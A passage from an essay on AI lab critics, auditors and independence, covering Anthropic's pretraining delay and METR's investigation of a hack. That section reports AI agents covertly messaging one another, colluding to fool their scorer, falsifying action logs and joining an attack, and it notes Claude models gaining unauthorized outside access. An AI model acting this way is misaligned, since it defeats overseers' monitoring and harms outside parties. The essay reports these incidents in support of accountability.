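The critics got only part of what they wanted, though. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison thought it should drop entirely. Lambert argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that academics and nonprofit researchers should have access without it. Many of the critics were customers, or researchers who needed the model for their work, and they wanted more help with AI development. People who oppose the labs for speeding up AI would be asking for the opposite, which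 would cost the company far more, so the episode is weak evidence that a lab would listen to them.

Praise cannot have caused the reversal, because it came afterwards, but it might affect the next one. Lambert, who studies openly available models, wrote that the secrecy had permanently reduced users' trust. If every critic took that view, a lab would gain less by correcting a mistake quickly. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly settled and complained about people who planned to hold it against Anthropic forever.

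### The delayed training run, November 2026

In April, Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would use its competitors' behavior as an excuse to go ahead with almost anything, however risky, if stopping required a major sacrifice. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever made such a sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. He also wrote that he had more hope for a lab taking a stand now than for one promising to take a stand later.

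On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the start had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects.

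Whether this meets Mowshowitz's test depends on how much a six-week delay matters. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Both could be right, since a delay can set one company far back against its rivals and still be much shorter than the slowdown that safety requires. In that case the delay would be good evidence of Anthropic's sincerity but would do very little to make anyone safer.

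The group's response also shows that people who want a halt can still give credit. Lifland commended Amodei for publishing his thinking and called the essay a step in the right direction. But the group wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei had rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) replied with *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He began by complaining that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential and asserts that all will be well if everyone does their job. He discussed Anthropic's own measures separately, under the heading "Anthropic Takes Voluntary Action".

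The delay followed months of pressure, much of it from inside the labs. Employees had signed the open letter asking for a slower pace, and Mowshowitz had defended them in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, arguing that they were asking for very little. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later, Amodei published his first essay in favor of slowing down. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, dismissed that essay as marketing, but the charge is harder to sustain now that Anthropic has delayed its own next product.

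This sequence fits the idea that public judgment moved Anthropic, but it also fits Amodei's claim that the company acted on its own initiative, and nothing published so far shows which is right. If pressure did matter, Anthropic's employees probably had more influence than any newsletter, since the company cannot build models without them. That would give some credit to the outright opponents, because calling for staff to leave threatens the company in a way that praising it cannot.

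## Access to the labs and independence from them

A lab can do without a particular writer far more easily than without its employees. It decides who interviews its executives, attends its meetings and tries new models before release. A critic who needs that access has a reason to soften an unfavorable judgment, even if nobody at the lab asks for it.

Early access matters especially to people who review models. Anthropic explained in *Behind the model launch* (2026) that a small group of customers gets a new Claude model days before everyone else, and that their assessments shape the version it releases. A reviewer outside such a group starts later, which is a disadvantage when readers want a verdict within the week.

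### What good relations can achieve

Steven Levy has reported on technology companies for more than four decades, and Facebook gave him extensive access for a book. He told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that the company said afterward that he had done a fair job and that nobody would ever get that access again. He had not interviewed its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the five years since.

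Levy did not think Zuckerberg was punishing him, and the two exchanged friendly texts after the book came out. He thought Zuckerberg no longer needed reporters, because podcasters let him deliver his message without difficult questions. Levy's fair treatment of Facebook had not preserved his access, and Facebook cut off the other reporters too. A writer who holds back criticism to keep access could therefore lose it anyway.

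Levy still thinks reporters should go inside companies when they can. He sat in on meetings at Anthropic and noticed how often the staff brought up Claude, which became a theme of his article. A lab's opponents can use such details too, since they can quote what its executives told him. At Microsoft, he asked for interviews about the company's anticompetitive behavior and published things it would not have chosen to make public. But he said that when a company lets him in, he does not go "to trash them" and will let it tell its story. This is a reasonable approach to writing a profile, but it would be awkward for a reporter who came to believe that the company should not exist.

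A critic can also stay on good terms with a lab in order to change what it does. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, which evaluated labs on safety, distinguished his "help labs improve" project from his "hold labs accountable" crusade. In 2024 he published *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of more than a dozen requests originally intended mainly to help labs improve. He considered Anthropic the best lab on safety and addressed it because it was the most likely to listen. He would have asked any other lab for most of the same things and many more.

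Stein-Perlman had sent most of the list to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, two weeks earlier. Hatfield-Dodds replied publicly and in detail. He said, for example, that AI safety had no established auditors or auditing standards yet, so a request to "let auditors audit" didn't specify whom to admit or what they could publish. Critics learn more from an answer like that than from a press release. The list's practical effect is harder to judge. Stein-Perlman later marked one request, for a program that rewards outsiders for finding faults, as done, but Anthropic had promised it more than a year before. Within three days of publishing the list, he said that publishing it had been a poor use of everyone's attention.

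His two projects call for attention to different labs. Someone trying to improve labs will spend the most time on the one that listens, which may be the one that least needs correcting, while someone trying to hold labs accountable should spend more time on the worst. Stein-Perlman began with a note ranking Anthropic first, because a reader who saw only a long list of its failings could easily have concluded that it ranked last.

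Good relations with a lab can also give a reviewer information that readers cannot use. One commenter on the list had criticized Anthropic several times and kept hearing that its conduct "wouldn't seem so bad if you knew what was happening behind the scenes." That may have been true, but the commenter had no way to check it. A reviewer who softens a verdict because of such a reassurance is asking readers to trust the lab on the reviewer's word.

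### Mowshowitz's rules and income

Mowshowitz considers himself a journalist, with rules friendlier to sources than usual. On the About page of Don't Worry About the Vase, he promises to keep a remark confidential even if the source asks only after making it, unless he has already published it. If he thinks a source should have asked for confidentiality, he raises the question himself. He also tries not to reveal secrets through his silences, a practice he calls "glomarization".

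These rules could encourage lab employees to talk to him. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he routinely ran his public comments past several colleagues, and that many employees probably said little online because this process was exhausting. But an executive could use the same rules to withdraw an embarrassing remark. When Mowshowitz leaves something out, readers also cannot tell whether he did not know it or had promised not to say it. The rules can make his coverage less complete, though they do not guarantee anyone a more favorable judgment.

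Another of Mowshowitz's rules is to sign no nondisclosure agreement that would stop him from revealing that it exists. He has signed some over the years, but he can at least tell readers when he is not free to discuss something. One of Stein-Perlman's requests was that Anthropic release everyone from nondisparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticize a company. These agreements mislead readers most when they are secret, because readers may mistake a signer's silence for approval.

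Mowshowitz's income from readers probably protects his independence most. He publishes everything free and gives paying subscribers nothing extra, so they are in effect donors. A lab cannot cut off this money by canceling an interview. He also works largely from system cards, published test results and users' reports, which a lab cannot easily withhold from him alone.

Mowshowitz's consulting could put more strain on his independence. He charges $1,000 an hour, or half that for noncommercial projects he considers fun and clearly beneficial, and clients can pay him to write a post. He refuses work he thinks would do net harm. If a lab hired him and he then reviewed its model, he would have an obvious conflict of interest. He names no clients on the page where he lists these terms and does not discuss early access to models there, but neither omission is evidence that he has worked for a lab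 or softened a review. Readers would need to know whether the lab under review had paid him or given him its model early, which they cannot learn from a general statement of principles.

In an episode of Cognitive Revolution sponsored by Anthropic's Claude, Mowshowitz said that Anthropic fell short of his minimum. The sponsorship went to the podcast, not to him, but the remark stayed in the episode.

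### Auditors who hope to be invited back

In the same episode, Labenz said that auditors, the outside organizations that examine labs' models, also face this problem. Their leaders had told him many times that their chief concern was staying on good terms with the labs so that they would be invited back. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, were then inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Labenz worried that OpenAI's executives could end their work at will. He suggested that the auditors, perhaps six to ten organizations, bargain collectively with the labs, as athletes do with sports leagues.

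Mowshowitz agreed that the problem was real but was fairly optimistic. He thought METR had become so prominent that shutting it out over a harsh report would cause a lab too much trouble. He also thought the labs wanted to know about their safety problems, and he expected users to quickly expose any report that wrongly found no problems.

Mowshowitz compared safety tests with bond ratings. If an agency gives a bond its highest rating when it deserves a slightly lower one, the bond still pays 97 percent of the time, and nobody learns of the mistake. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, lied so often that users would have found a favorable report on its honesty to be wrong within two days. OpenAI would have briefly fooled the 20 or so people who, like him, read system cards, and they would then have become angry critics.

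This works for faults that appear in ordinary use, but some of the most serious ones do not. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal prototype that it had not intended to release, so no customer could have exposed it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and, according to the Office of Representative Lieu, found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. Anthropic had missed these incidents even though it had the records, which its users had never seen.

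Biological weapons are a harder case for his argument. Mowshowitz put the chance of a serious biological incident in the next 12 months at about 5 percent. If so, an auditor who wrongly approved a model's biological safeguards would have at least a 95 percent chance of no disaster exposing the error that year. Researchers might still find the weakness by testing the released model, but if only an incident could reveal it, the approval would be much more like his bond rating than the o3 case. He also said that hacking tends to give warnings of increasing severity, whereas a pathogen either can sustain a pandemic or cannot.

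### What METR could investigate

The investigation Labenz had asked about became public three weeks later. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they worked together to fool the program that would score them. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated.

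These findings are unflattering to OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called them "straight up rationalist fiction, except it is real." In his review of OpenAI's own report the day before, he credited the company with some good practical steps but was disappointed that it had reflected so little on its decisions and safety culture.

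The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period and the questions they could cover. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. It could also remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. But it twice invited the team back and supplied more data after they reported gaps.

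METR took no payment, but the team accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze more than a thousand very long records. The team warned that this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation, Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*.

OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages in response. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with companies and that they did not want to discourage labs from inviting investigators after future incidents. They said these concerns had affected their judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

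Labenz had described this pressure. It also resembles Mowshowitz's argument for praising disclosure, because in both cases people avoid making a lab regret its openness. But readers can see his praise and discount it, whereas they cannot see how a passage read before the auditors toned it down. They know from the footnote that the auditors did this, but not which passages they changed.

Mowshowitz told his readers that he would trust METR's report by default instead of repeating "METR reports that" throughout. That is sensible in a long review, but it means his independence from OpenAI only partly protects readers. If OpenAI's terms kept something important out of the report, he would probably miss it too.

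Auditors can get better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, which users never see, for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control.

METR also kept working with at least one leading lab after the Hugging Face report. Its president gave the United States Senate written testimony about the incident in September 2026, and in October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. This fits Mowshowitz's view that METR can risk being harsh, but it is little evidence of whether smaller auditors can.

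Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wanted a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony, because as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Mowshowitz had told Labenz that guaranteeing auditors access would be hard without heavy government rules, so he and the experts agree at least that private agreements have limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) credited OpenAI and Anthropic with disclosing their incidents but argued that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system."

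### Whether balance is the safe choice

Mixing praise with blame could itself be a way to stay welcome at the labs. A writer who calls for a lab to close will probably lose its goodwill, but only praising the lab will lose the trust of skeptical readers. A reviewer who praises some things and criticizes others can avoid both problems without having to say whether the lab should exist.

One critic described a rule of this kind at a large funder of AI safety work. The critic thought grantees could safely mix praise and criticism of Anthropic if they took no controversial overall position, but that telling the company it was harmful or should stop was risky. Another critic believed people in the field welcomed detailed scorecards more than challenges to a lab's whole strategy. Mowshowitz's long, itemized reviews somewhat resemble scorecards, but neither critic was writing about him, and the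 unwritten incentives they described are hard to verify.

But Mowshowitz does judge the labs overall. He ranks Anthropic above OpenAI but gives both failing grades. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he rejected a claim by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, that things would probably go extraordinarily well "with even moderate prudence". He thought that even if people did everything basically right, the odds of disaster would remain large unless countries cooperated on a scale with little precedent.

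He also proposed holding developers strictly liable, perhaps even criminally, when an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally. He wanted labs to fear that an attack by their models could bankrupt them. He later opposed punishing OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack, because he considered it an accident and expected punishment to encourage cover-ups. Even so, he would have been unlikely to propose criminal liability for developers if his main concern had been getting another invitation from them.

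He is less direct about whether the labs should be allowed to continue. He told Labenz that he would move toward advocating a global pause if AI began automating AI research on a large scale and improving itself, or if a biological or hacking threat arose that developers could not defeat by releasing a better model first. By November he thought Anthropic's newest model had already crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, so his critics can fairly ask how much more automation would lead him to call for a pause.
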